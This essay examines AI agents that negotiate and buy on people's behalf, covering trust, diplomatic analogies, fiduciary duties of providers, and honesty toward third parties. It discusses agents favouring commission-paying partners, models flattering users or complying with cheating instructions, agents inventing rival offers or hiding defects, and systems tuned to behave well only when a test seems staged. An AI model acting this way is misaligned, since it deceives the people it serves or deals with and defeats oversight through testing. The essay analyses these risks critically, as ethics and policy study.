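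A track record can help her if it measures the right thing. The provider might advertise that 95 per cent of its customers found a flat within a week and were happy with it. She can't learn about the $100 from this, because none of those customers knew what their landlord would have accepted. A tester could find out by playing the landlord in 200 negotiations over similar flats. She would always be willing to accept $1,300, but would present half of the flats as belonging to a letting company that pays the provider commission. If the AI agent settled at $1,320 on average for the ordinary flats and $1,390 for the others, the tester would know that it favoured the provider's partner by $70 a month, without having to decide whether it has motives.

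Such tests have limits. The result applies to the version tested, which the provider may update next month. A dishonest provider could tune the system to behave well whenever a negotiation looked staged. Average results are also a poor guide to how the system will treat an unusual customer. The nurse works nights, so for her a quiet flat is one that isn't next to a school, and a tester may never have tried a case like hers.

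Enforceable duties could cover some of what the tests miss. The law might require the provider to seek the best terms for its customer, and fine it for steering her towards a partner's flats. Like Potter's employer, the provider would then behave well out of fear, which Baier would call reliance and not trust. Simion and Willard-Kyle, however, argue, roughly, that we may trust someone by default to do what an operative norm requires of them, unless we have reason to doubt it. Simion and Christoph Kelp published further replies on trustworthy AI in 2025. Whether this is trust or reliance, a duty does little unless someone can detect a breach and has a reason to pursue it. The nurse loses $1,200 over a year, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge her. The log that Bryson recommends would show every message the AI agent sent, but not that the landlord would have taken $1,300.

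Tests and duties therefore work better together. Staged negotiations can reveal a bias that no single customer could see, and a regulator can use the results to fine the provider on behalf of all customers. Neither the tests nor the duties require a theory of the machine's motives. But they don't cover judgements too particular to test and too small to complain about, such as whether to spend another hour looking for a flat away from the school. For those, the nurse has to count on the goodwill of the people at the company towards their customers, which is trust in Baier's sense.

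## The case for machines as loyal ambassadors of the people they serve

An ambassador bargains far from home, knows things the foreign ministry doesn't, and could accept a poor deal without anyone at home realising it was poor. Governments manage this risk with rules about who may speak for them, how ambassadors stay in touch and how an appointment ends. If similar rules worked for software, ordinary people could have software represent them.

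People most need a machine to represent them when the other side already uses software. A company can apply algorithms to all its customers at once, while each customer has to read the terms by herself. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* treats this as a matter of parity and argues that people cannot respond to each algorithm that tracks them unless they have tools of their own and policies that support those tools.

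### What states expect of an ambassador

The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) contains most of the rules for ambassadors. An embassy represents its state, protects the interests of that state and its nationals, negotiates with the host government, and reports home on what it has learned by lawful means. Suppose a café owner wants the same service on a small scale, and tells an AI agent to renegotiate her contract with a coffee roaster and pay at most $18 a kilo.

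An ambassador presents credentials to the host state when taking up the post. The café owner's AI agent would likewise need proof that she sent it and that it may sign for her, or the roaster could be bargaining with an impostor. The host state also has to approve an ambassador in advance, and it can refuse without giving a reason. Similarly, the roaster could insist on talking to a human.

The Convention protects messages between an embassy and its government, including those in code. It has no article on instructions and leaves the content of the messages to the government. The café owner's mandate to her AI agent should be private in the same way. If the agent's credentials showed that it could agree to pay up to $18 a kilo, the roaster would ask for $18. The credentials should therefore show that the agent has the power to sign, and perhaps a generous ceiling on the whole contract, but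 not her real limit.

Once talks begin, the AI agent makes and answers offers as an envoy would. It could report back more fully than any ambassador, since it can keep every message. It might also pass on what it has learned, such as that the roaster has just lost two large customers and is keen to settle. But a café owner who receives forty pages will probably read only the summary, which the AI agent also writes.

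Either state can end an ambassador's mission. The sending state can do so by notifying the host that the ambassador's functions are over. The host can declare an ambassador *persona non grata* at any time, again without giving a reason, and the sending state must then recall the person or end the appointment. Similarly, the café owner needs to be able to withdraw her AI agent and tell the roaster, who might otherwise reasonably rely on a promise the agent makes the next day. The roaster needs some way to get rid of an AI agent that sends abusive messages or three hundred offers an hour.

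### Where the comparison fails

The company that runs the café owner's AI agent may also run the roaster's. It would then have both her limit of $18 and the roaster's minimum of, say, $15, and the roaster, with hundreds of accounts, might be a much more valuable customer. In diplomacy, several states may appoint the same person as their ambassador to another state, unless the host objects, but that person doesn't also represent the host to them. Diplomats should also, in principle, be nationals of the state that sends them, which is a rough sign of whose side they are on, and AI agents have no comparable sign.

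AI agents also differ from ambassadors in that they can be copied. A host state can keep an embassy to a size it considers reasonable, but the café owner could open talks with two hundred roasters at almost no cost, and most of them would spend staff time on offers she had no intention of taking. Copies also share faults, so while one ambassador's bad judgement harms one set of relations, a flaw in a popular AI agent could cost every café that uses it fifty cents a kilo in the same week.

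Diplomatic immunity protects an ambassador from the host country's courts but not from his own state's, so he could be tried at home for selling out his country, and he would certainly lose his career. An AI agent has no career or money to lose. It also earns nothing for itself, but its provider may be tempted to profit from its work, for example by taking a commission from the roaster. Diplomats may not practise a trade or profession for personal profit in the host country, and a machine version of that rule would have to apply to the provider.

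Diplomatic immunity should not carry over to AI agents. States grant it so that embassies can do their work, not to benefit the diplomats. If a café's AI agent deceives a roaster about the café's finances, the roaster needs somebody to sue.

### IEEE's legal proxy

IEEE's own proposal is narrower than an ambassador's role because it mostly concerns personal data. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* would give everyone an "algorithmic agent" that could act as their "legal proxy" in the digital world. Much of the time, the agent would work like an ad blocker, applying terms its user had already set. It would ask the user about new or unusual requests.

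In IEEE's example, most people would share all their medical data with a spouse but not with the local gym. The gym may need only basic information about a member's heart or general health, and it would rather not store her cancer records because it could be liable for them. This is an easy case, since a proxy that sent the gym only the heart data would suit both sides, but it would be harder if the gym's owner also sold health insurance and so had a reason to want the other records.

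The proxy could also set conditions for sharing data, ask for payment, and withdraw consent if the recipient broke the terms. The user could override it if she decided a service was worth the conditions. This keeps her in charge, but it also lets the gym get around the proxy by keeping her out until she overrides it. IEEE therefore wants institutions to accept whichever proxy a person brings, without constraints that would make some proxies unusable.

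That is the opposite of diplomatic practice, in which the host can reject any envoy. One reason to treat the cases differently is that the Convention was written for sovereign equals, and a customer is not her bank's equal. She cannot easily do without an account, so a bank that refused her proxy would in effect deny her any representation. A café does not depend on a small coffee roaster in this way, so there seems to be little reason to make the roaster deal with a machine.

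IEEE also imagined people broadcasting their terms over Bluetooth in public places that use facial recognition. Nobody would have to honour these terms, but even where they were ignored, the broadcast would leave a timestamped record of the person's objection. IEEE reasonably described this as a form of peaceful protest.

IEEE's attempts to standardise such proxies have fallen short of the hopes expressed in the book. In March 2017 it authorised project P7006, *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), for a personal AI that would negotiate for its user and act as a proxy in decisions between machines. The user would control its inputs, rules and values. The working group expected to finish in August 2018. The project has probably lapsed, since its authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021 and an undated IEEE list of AI standards includes 7005 and 7007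 but not P7006.

In January 2026, IEEE published a more modest standard, IEEE 7012, for machine-readable privacy terms (IEEE, 2026). A person offers a website, app or AI agent one or more standard agreements from a list kept by an independent, non-business body, much as artists choose a Creative Commons licence. The other side accepts one of them, and both keep matching records in case of a dispute. Software can do this for either party, but the standard doesn't cover negotiation over the terms. The person's software therefore only presents fixed terms, which at least prevents the other side from negotiating worse ones.

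Companies still have to adopt the standard. Customer Commons, which worked to get it created and coined the name "MyTerms", is one of the groups promoting it. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes the groups' goal as getting the standard adopted in practice. Curtis (2026), in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, proposes a way to negotiate, sign and audit such contracts, but it is a draft that expires in November 2026.

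### Duties borrowed from doctors and trustees

A proxy could follow all these standards and still steer its user towards companies that pay its provider. Several writers would prevent this by giving AI companies the fiduciary duties that lawyers, doctors and trustees already have. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that digital companies should be "information fiduciaries". In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner proposed loyalty as a new way to align the interests of everyone with a stake in an AI system. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, acknowledges that their work overlaps with his, but thinks that nobody had yet worked out the full set of duties or what a company would have to do to meet them.

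Lange begins with the control companies keep over an AI assistant after people come to depend on it. They can change its behaviour, memory and goals, and users cannot inspect any of this. Control and dependence are not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers control their employees without owing them one. The company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. Lange argues that it does so by designing a product that seems attentive to the user's concerns and encourages her to rely on it. Courts often hold fiduciaries to an undertaking like this even when the contract disclaims it.

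In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) similarly argues that a company that gives its chatbot the human-like manner of a trusted adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities. People go to a doctor, for example, because they can't judge a treatment for themselves, and the law stops the doctor from exploiting that.

Neither argument fully fits a machine ambassador. An AI agent that renews someone's car insurance every year may never chat with her, so Erickson's argument would hardly apply to it, even though it spends her money. Lange gives weight to how long people use a system and how much they tell it. A general assistant that someone has used for months would qualify, but the case is weaker for a tool used for a single session, even if it sells the user's car for $3,000 too little. He also notes that some legal relationships, including trusteeship and agency, carry fiduciary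 duties from the start, though he doesn't include AI assistants among them. Still, a company whose AI agent signs contracts in a customer's name looks much like a legal agent, and that may be a better basis for a machine ambassador's duties than friendliness or long use.

Loyalty is the central duty. Erickson imagines someone asking for advice about small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders. At a minimum, the platform should disclose the funding, and if the conflict is serious enough, it should decline to advise. Lange is stricter about what counts as a breach. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made on that basis. This standard would help the nurse, who would only have to show that the provider let its commission influence how it built the AI agent,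 not that she lost money as a result.

Care means using competent and informed judgement, and Lange holds that it includes a duty to investigate. Suppose an AI agent renegotiates phone contracts for 50,000 people, and those who write to it in their second language pay 6 per cent more than the rest. No customer could notice this from her own bill, but the provider could find it in an afternoon. On Lange's account, a provider that could look for such patterns but doesn't has breached its duty, even if there are none to find.

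Erickson adds a duty of confidentiality. A couple might tell an AI agent that they need a flat by June because they are expecting a baby. A landlord who learned this would hold out for a higher rent, and a pram company would pay for the news. A fiduciary provider could not tell either of them without the couple's explicit permission. This duty conflicts with the duty of care, because a provider that makes conversations unreadable to itself can't look for harmful patterns in them. Lange would let a provider choose such a design to protect its users' privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. The same design could serve either purpose, so an outsider can tell which one the provider had in mind only if it recorded its reasons.

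Candour requires a provider to tell people what they need to know to protect themselves, including when it changes the product. If it replaces the model behind an AI agent halfway through someone's house purchase, and the new model concedes faster, it should tell the buyer beforehand and give her time to take over. Lange cites a study of a companion app whose makers changed the companion's behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the user community rose about fivefold. Those users felt they had lost a friend, so the figure is a poor guide to how house buyers would react, but it shows that people can come to depend on a particular version of a product.

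Lange's remaining duty, good faith, limits the reasons for which a provider may use its power. A provider might decide that haggling is bad for people, make its AI agent more conciliatory, announce the change, and lose money as a result. Lange would still call this a breach, even if the provider is right about haggling, because customers did not sign up for the provider's view of how they should live. His remedy is to let them choose, for instance through a setting. This partly answers the worry about paternalism that IEEE's demand for beneficial systems raised. All these duties are owed to the principal, and what the AI agent owes the landlord or the roaster is a separate matter.

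### A printer and its commission

A retired music teacher who prints a lot of sheet music asks an AI agent to buy him a printer for less than $200. Two models meet his instructions, and the shops that sell them pay the agent's provider different commissions.

| | Printer A | Printer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $180 | $150 |
| Ink over three years | $120 | $330 |
| Total cost to the teacher | $300 | $480 |
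| Provider's commission | $3.60 (2 per cent) | $12 (8 per cent) |

The AI agent buys Printer B and reports, truthfully, that it chose the cheaper one. The teacher loses $180 so that the provider can earn another $8.40. He would gladly have paid a $10 fee to be steered to Printer A. The provider would then have made $13.60, and the teacher would have been $170 better off. They don't make this deal because the teacher doesn't know there is anything to pay for and couldn't easily tell a loyal service from one that only claimed to be loyal.

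The AI agent could come to prefer high commissions without anyone at the company intending it. If the provider tries out several versions and keeps whichever earns the most per customer, it may end up with one that favours Printer B.

Lange thinks this kind of conflict is harder to remove from an AI assistant than from a human profession. A firm can change how it pays a financial adviser without changing her expertise, whereas engineers often train a commercial assistant to improve the same measure that makes money. Lange is referring to engagement, or how much people use a product and whether they come back. Shop commissions may be easier to handle, because a provider can keep them out of the software that ranks printers. But it would also have to keep them out of training, or the AI agent could learn which shops pay best from the choices the company rewarded.

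### Disclosure, bans and AI agents that people own

The easiest remedy is to tell the teacher about the commission. Erickson suggests a notice at the top of the message whenever a reasonable person would think the AI agent compromised. "We may earn a commission" would be true of both printers, so it would not help him choose. A useful notice would state that the provider earns $8.40 more on Printer B and that he will pay $180 more to own it. A provider that sent that notice would sell very few of Printer B, so there is reason to expect providers to use the vaguer one.

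Disclosure also works better for advice than for delegation. The teacher handed over the purchase to avoid studying printers, and if the AI agent buys overnight, he won't read the notice until the printer is on its way. A general warning when he signs up would do little better. Lange similarly argues that when users are warned that an assistant tends to flatter them, they forget the warning or assume that the present conversation is an exception.

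Lange takes a stricter approach from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgement, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. Eliminating the printer conflict would mean taking no commissions and charging the teacher instead. If he buys thirty things a year at an average commission of $6, the provider would lose $180 a year and need to charge him $15 a month to replace it. Some people would not pay that, and those with the least money would be the first to go without. A subscription also creates another conflict, because the provider wants him to keep subscribing, and pleasing him may achieve that more easily than telling him he doesn't need a new printer.

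A flat $6 from every shop would remove part of the conflict, because the provider would have no reason to prefer Printer B to Printer A. It would still earn nothing by sending him to use the library's printer. Lange would neutralise a conflict internally, by separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from those who design what affects users, bringing in independent reviewers, recording the basis of each decision, and making identifiable people responsible. These precautions are reasonable, but a customer can't see whether they work. An outside tester could get some idea by staging purchases, as with the staged negotiations over flats.

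The teacher could avoid the provider by running a freely available model on his own computer. This resembles IEEE's proxy, and no company could quietly change the AI agent's preferences or take a cut of each sale. But whoever trained the model may have used reviews that printer makers paid for, and shops may refuse to deal with the agent. Nobody would be checking thousands of purchases for the patterns that a duty of care would oblige a provider to look for. Lange leaves open whether fiduciary duties would then fall on the model's developer, on whoever runs it, or on neither. Since the teacher runs the agent himself, he might have nobody to complain to when it makes a mistake, even if it is perfectly loyal.

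For purchases that an AI agent makes alone, a ban on payments that vary with the product looks like the best of these remedies. It works even if the teacher reads nothing, it costs him less than a full subscription might, and a regulator can check compliance in the provider's accounts. Disclosure is a sensible addition for any conflicts that remain. AI agents that people own will probably suit only the minority who can maintain them, although their existence could push the companies to behave better.

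### Who would owe the duties

One objection is that software is a tool, and nobody thinks a hammer or a stove should be loyal. Erickson replies that chatbots, unlike hammers, play the part of an adviser. In any case, he adds, the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy chatbots. Bryson also holds those companies responsible.

Often more than one company is involved, as when one trains the model and another uses it to run a shopping service. Lange would assign duties according to control. The company that trains the model would owe loyalty in choosing what to train it for, and the one that monitors and updates the service would owe care and good faith in doing so. Companies that share control would share the duties. The teacher cannot know which company controls what, so it would help him to be able to claim against the one he dealt with and leave it to recover the money from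 the other.

It is harder to say whether a company with a hundred million customers could keep such duties. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices meet a duty of care, though they too could have complained that it was unworkable. But a law firm can turn away a client whose opponent it already represents. A large provider will serve tenants and landlords, cafés and roasters every day, and cannot turn them all away. Lange mentions conflicts between users but leaves them for later work. The provider could at least stop each AI agent from seeing the other side's instructions, and arrange its own fees so that it earns the same whichever side does better.

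Lange reports that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised objections of this kind to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that the conflict is built into these companies' business, that nobody could enforce the duties on such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might prevent stronger regulation. Lange answers by limiting his claim to assistants that people use over an extended period, and by presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This only partly meets the objections, because he admits that a company could adopt some of his measures, announce that it had complied and leave the conflict in place.

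Some of the duties should be easier for a large provider to meet than for a small one. Keeping commissions out of the rankings takes about as much work for ten million customers as for ten thousand, and harmful patterns are easier to find with more data. But a mass-market provider can't easily know what is best for a particular person, as a family solicitor might after twenty years. It doesn't know whether the music teacher would enjoy his trips to the library. It would do better to promise less than a solicitor does: to follow each customer's instructions, prevent payments from others from influencing its choices, and ask the customer when the instructions don't cover a decision. That would make its AI agents closer to instructed delegates than to trustees.

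## What a machine representative owes to other people

The duties that Lange and Erickson would impose on providers protect the principal. They don't settle how her AI agent should treat the people it deals with on her behalf, who did not choose it and may not know it is a machine.

One view is that an AI agent should do its best for its principal within the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) bases this view on the law of agency, which governs people who do business for others. A human agent owes her principal a fiduciary duty of loyalty, so she must, for example, pass on any saving she makes on a purchase. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal in the same way, "except when the actions violate the law".

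On the other view, an AI agent owes honesty and some consideration to everyone it deals with, whether or not the law requires it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes this position. The two views require the same conduct in most transactions, but they conflict when a lie would be legal and get the principal a better price.

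### When the developer's values cost the principal money

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500. Two sellers offer identical phonographs, and the agent buys the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent's developer trained into it. The user gets a phonograph within his budget, but he doesn't know that he has paid, say, $25 more than he needed to for a cause he may not share. A human agent who did this would have breached her duty of loyalty. In Riedl and Desai's view, the developer has imposed its own definition of harmlessness on the user, and it is unclear who would be liable.

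This is a good objection to the phonograph purchase, but it could also count against honesty. An AI agent that refuses to lie sometimes costs its principal money too, and that refusal also comes from the developer's training. Riedl and Desai write that loyalty can mean maximising the principal's benefit "above all else". Taken literally, that would oblige an AI agent to tell any profitable lie that the law allows. They don't draw this conclusion, and they keep honesty among the values that developers should train for and want to extend it.

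The two cases differ in whom the developer's rule protects. The phonograph buyer's money went to a general cause that had nothing to do with how the AI agent treated the seller. A rule against lying protects the person on the other side of the deal, whom the lie would harm. It also matters whether the principal knows about the rule. Someone hiring an AI agent that openly refuses to lie can choose a different one, but the phonograph buyer did not have that choice.

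Agency law gives third parties some protection. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists usually consider only a program and the person who sets its goal, whereas agency law also covers the person the agent deals with. If an agent buying something says whom she represents and has the authority to make the contract, the contract binds her principal. If she conceals that she represents anyone, the seller can treat her as the buyer and sue her for payment. She also implicitly guarantees that she has the authority she claims, so a seller who loses money because she lacked it can sue her for the loss.

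An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so a seller who deals with one has even more need to know who it is acting for. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no customer to charge. The restaurant might still welcome an AI agent booking for a regular customer, but it has to be able to tell that agent from a reseller's bot.

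Principals also benefit from these protections. If they could keep the good deals their representatives made and disown the bad ones, few people would deal with representatives.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic distinguishes between Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, and other people whose interests it should take into account, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent its interests. If the other side uses its own AI agent, which may be another copy of Claude, Claude should be courteous as long as that agent is. Claude doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions, and can treat it with suspicion if it behaves badly.

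Anthropic generally ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness to the customer. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes part of the company's reasoning, which is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them. A buyer talking to a seller's AI agent needs that trust as much as the seller does.

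OpenAI gives customers more control. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its rules for model behaviour, instructs models not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". This is a default that the user or the developer of an app can override with an explicit instruction, but not with a hint or a vague goal. OpenAI's safety rules and its requirement to comply with the law rank higher, and users cannot override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, again describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override.

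In an example from OpenAI, a developer builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4, wants to keep that secret, and tells Fred to deflect questions about it. When a user asks, Fred should answer that it isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI adds that a developer who uses its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies and could face action against their account. So a model may follow an instruction to deceive that the developer was not allowed to give, and OpenAI would have to catch the developer afterwards.

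OpenAI chose this arrangement because it doesn't want to impose its morality on its customers. It explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which its models should not pursue independently. If it trained them to decide which instructions were good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is close to Riedl and Desai's complaint about the phonograph. OpenAI's rules would also forbid that purchase, because its models may not adopt goals that nobody with authority has given them.

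The argument for following a user's instructions out of respect for his autonomy is weaker when he tells an AI agent to deceive someone else. A user who asks for a one-sided essay is choosing what he reads himself, but a seller who tells his agent to mislead a buyer is choosing what she believes, and she has no way to override his instruction. Respect for people's autonomy is then a reason to protect her from it.

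OpenAI gives third parties some protection beyond the default. It wants its models to choose actions that cause little disruption to both users and third parties. It also lists deception and hacking among the high-risk activities a model must never undertake without explicit authorisation. A model may consider third parties' likely goals when it interprets an instruction, but it may not take it upon itself to enforce morality.

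Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people excessively, which OpenAI's rules discouraged. OpenAI attributed this partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Buyers don't rate a seller's AI agent, so if the provider trains it on users' ratings, the training will reflect only the seller's satisfaction.

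### Selling a piano

A man who has to move out of his house by the 30th asks an AI agent to sell his piano. He would like $1,800 but will take $1,200. A woman who wants a piano for her daughter will pay up to $1,600, so any price between $1,200 and $1,600 would leave both better off.

She begins by asking what the lowest price is. On either view, the AI agent should keep the $1,200 to itself. She knows that the seller must have a minimum, and she hasn't revealed her own maximum. According to *Claude’s constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Anthropic allows Claude to decline to reveal instructions that a business wants kept private, but Claude shouldn't deceive people about whether they exist. The AI agent could similarly say that the seller has a minimum and that it won't disclose it. It may also keep quiet about the 30th, since she would probably wait until the 29th if she knew.

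An AI agent keeping a secret should decline to comment on every guess about it, including the first. If the other person asks whether the minimum is $1,000, then $1,100, then $1,200, and the agent truthfully says no twice and then declines to comment, she can infer that it is $1,200. OpenAI describes the same problem with users who try to extract a model's confidential instructions one word at a time.

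It is less clear whether an AI agent may say "he won't take less than $1,500" when he would. People often bluff like this. In the United States, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers ordinarily don't treat what a client says he would settle for as a material fact, which leaves lawyers room to bluff. On the view that only the law limits an agent's loyalty to its client, the AI agent should probably bluff too, but on the view that it must also be honest, the statement is a lie, however common. An honest AI agent can get much of the same effect by saying "I'm not accepting $1,400 today", as long as that's true.

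OpenAI's default would prevent the bluff unless the seller authorised it. Its rules on confidential information complicate this, because OpenAI would rather a model refuse to answer than lie, but would rather it lie than reveal something that an instruction explicitly marks as confidential. The company wrote that ranking to deal with people who try to extract a model's hidden instructions, and may not have meant it to apply to prices.

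Inventing a rival buyer is worse than exaggerating the seller's reluctance. Suppose a woman has offered $1,350 and the two sides would have settled at $1,400. The seller's AI agent tells her that someone else has offered $1,550, so she pays $1,560. The lie cost her $160. She would expect a seller to exaggerate his reluctance and can discount for that, but she can't check a claim about a rival offer and has good reason to act on it.

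Lying in a negotiation is sometimes grounds for a lawsuit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), a landlord had falsely told a tenant that someone else had offered a much higher rent, and the tenant agreed to pay it. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue for deceit. Where courts rule this way, an AI agent that is loyal to its user within the law should, in theory, act the same as an honest one. But other courts may be more tolerant of sharp bargaining, and hardly anyone would sue over $160, so an agent that lied whenever a lawsuit was unlikely would lie quite often.

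False rival offers also hurt honest sellers. Suppose 100 people are selling pianos through the same AI agent, and 25 of them have another offer. If the agent never makes one up, buyers can believe all 25. If it invents offers for the other 75, only a quarter of its claims are true, and sensible buyers will ignore them. The 25 sellers with real offers then lose the benefit. Human liars cause the same problem, but they each decide separately whether to lie, while a shared agent's policy applies to all its sellers at once.

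The AI agent should tell the woman that it is a machine, because she may be mentioning her daughter in the hope that a person will feel sorry for her. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to identify both themselves and the person they represent, and note that developers do not yet treat this as part of honesty. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude must never deny being an AI "to a user who sincerely wants to know". In a negotiation, however, the user is the seller, so the buyer has to depend on Anthropic's more general requirement that Claude be honest with the other party. It would be simpler for the agent to say in its first message that it is an AI selling a piano for the owner.

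An AI agent selling a piano for its owner can wait to give his name and address until a buyer agrees to come and see the piano. Riedl and Desai want agents to disclose whom they represent so that the other party can judge whether that person will keep his side of the bargain and knows whom to hold responsible if he doesn't. The buyer doesn't need the owner's address for that until she is about to hand over money. Riedl and Desai expect payment systems to handle most of this disclosure in many online purchases, since a shop won't accept an order without a card or an account. But bargaining comes before payment, so an AI agent can make promises for some time before any system checks who sent it.

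Suppose the piano also has a cracked block inside, so that it won't stay in tune. The woman would notice a sticking key as soon as she played the piano, but she might not find the crack until the tuner came. Sellers' legal duty to disclose such defects varies by place. An honest AI agent should tell her about the crack, because saying nothing would leave her believing she was buying a working instrument. Telling her may cost the seller several hundred dollars, far more than the lie about the rival offer would have earned him.

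An AI agent owes other people a little consideration as well as honesty. If it is selling a piano, it doesn't have to tell the buyer that similar pianos sell for $1,300, since finding that out is her responsibility. Nor does it have to lower the price when she mentions that she has just lost her job. But if she says she has already promised her daughter a piano, the agent shouldn't ask her to imagine her daughter's disappointment at not getting one. Doing so would involve no false statement and would probably be legal, so an agent whose loyalty was limited only by the law might well try it.

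### How people behave when a machine acts for them

Experiments show that handing a task to a machine can change the instructions people give, although not always in the same direction.

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found that people were fairer when they acted through a machine. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People who programmed a machine to play for them made fairer offers than people who played directly. The same was true in the impunity game, a variant where proposers keep their share even if the offer is rejected, so proposers were probably not being generous only because they feared rejection.

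In a second experiment, participants were less likely to accept unfair offers when machine representatives were involved. In a third, which had no machines, participants decided in advance how they would respond to each situation, and this alone could make them fairer. So part of the effect probably comes from planning ahead, which makes people think about the other side's position and what rule would be reasonable.

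In *Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022), groups of six paid money into a common fund over several rounds. If the fund missed its target, everyone would probably lose whatever they had kept, so each player wanted the target met but preferred the others to pay for it. Groups contributed more and succeeded more often when the players delegated their decisions to artificial agents. The researchers suggest that delegating works as a commitment, because a player who has delegated can't stop paying mid-game out of temptation or resentment.

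The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with artificial agents, and such groups are likely to be the norm outside the laboratory for some time. Participants also wrongly expected the artificial agents to contribute less than people would. That belief could itself do harm if it leads people to contribute less.

By contrast, bargaining experience seems to make people more accepting of deception. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) studied how willing people were to endorse deceptive negotiating tactics, including ones a machine might use for them, and found that a tough opponent made them more willing. The piano seller might want an honest AI agent at first, then change his mind after three buyers waste his time. But endorsing a tactic in a study is easier than using it on a real person, so results like these may overstate how often people would tell an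 AI agent to lie.

The largest set of experiments is on cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most used a die-roll task, in which people report the number they rolled and earn more for a higher number. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they chose only how far the machine should aim for accuracy or for profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest.

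Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the language models usually complied, while most of the human agents refused. They found a similar gap in a task about reporting income for tax. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

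Third parties lose the protection of these refusals when machines replace people. A dishonest employer has to find an employee who will go along with him, and some won't. Köbis and colleagues tried to restore this protection by adding warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit prohibition on the particular kind of cheating worked better than a general appeal to ethics, but usually didn't eliminate the problem.

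### Explicit rules and vague goals

Delegating made people fairer in the ultimatum game and more dishonest in the die-roll task, partly because of how they gave their instructions. To program an offer in the ultimatum game, a participant had to write down a division of the money, and "$9 for me and $1 for you" looks greedy in writing. Participants in the die-roll task who turned a dial towards profit never had to tell a lie or even describe one. They could let the machine determine how to maximise profit, and perhaps tell themselves that they hadn't asked it to cheat.

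This can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave explicit rules in the die-roll task were still less honest than people who reported their own rolls. The victims also differ. An uneven split in the ultimatum game leaves another player with the smaller share, while a false die roll takes money only from the researchers, which many participants may regard as harmless. The norms differ too, since almost everyone knows that an even split is fair, but the die-roll task gives people an excuse to overstate their rolls in private. In the collective-risk game, someone who commits to contributing is also protecting her own money.

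The piano sale resembles each of these experiments in some respects. The buyer is identifiable, as in the ultimatum game, but the seller never has to face her. His most natural instruction is "get me the best price you can", which is as vague as the profit dial. An AI agent that pursues this goal without limits could invent a rival buyer, and the seller might never know.

The die-roll results strengthen the case for OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. Under that rule, "get the best price" doesn't authorise a lie. The seller would have to type something like "tell her that someone has offered $1,550", and the results suggest that far fewer people would do this than would set a vague goal and hope the model lies. Some people would still type it, however, and Köbis and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the model to refuse. Anthropic's stricter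 position covers those cases if its models follow it.

Providers could also use the finding about planning ahead. Before bargaining starts, the AI agent might ask the seller whether it should mention the crack and whether it may lie about other offers. The seller would then decide in writing how to treat buyers in general, before any of them has annoyed him. Nobody has shown that this would work as well in a real sale as it does in a game about dividing a few dollars.

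### Apologies, praise and bad news from a machine

A woman buying a piano probably doesn't care much whether a person or an AI agent typed "$1,400". She would care more if the tuner ruined the piano and had an AI agent apologise. With some messages, such as apologies, the recipient wants to know that another person thought about her.

In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Cardon and Coman (2025) surveyed about 1,100 professionals, who read messages that a supervisor might write with varying amounts of AI help to congratulate a team. When the supervisor had used little help, 83 per cent considered the message sincere, compared with 40 to 52 per cent when the supervisor had used a lot. Readers often found the AI-assisted messages professional enough, so poor writing does not explain why fewer considered them sincere.

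AI help also appears to make apologies less effective. In *AI-Mediated Apology in a Multilingual Work Context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that recipients thought an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when AI had helped with it. This is hard on someone who doesn't write the recipient's language well and used a translation tool to get the apology right.

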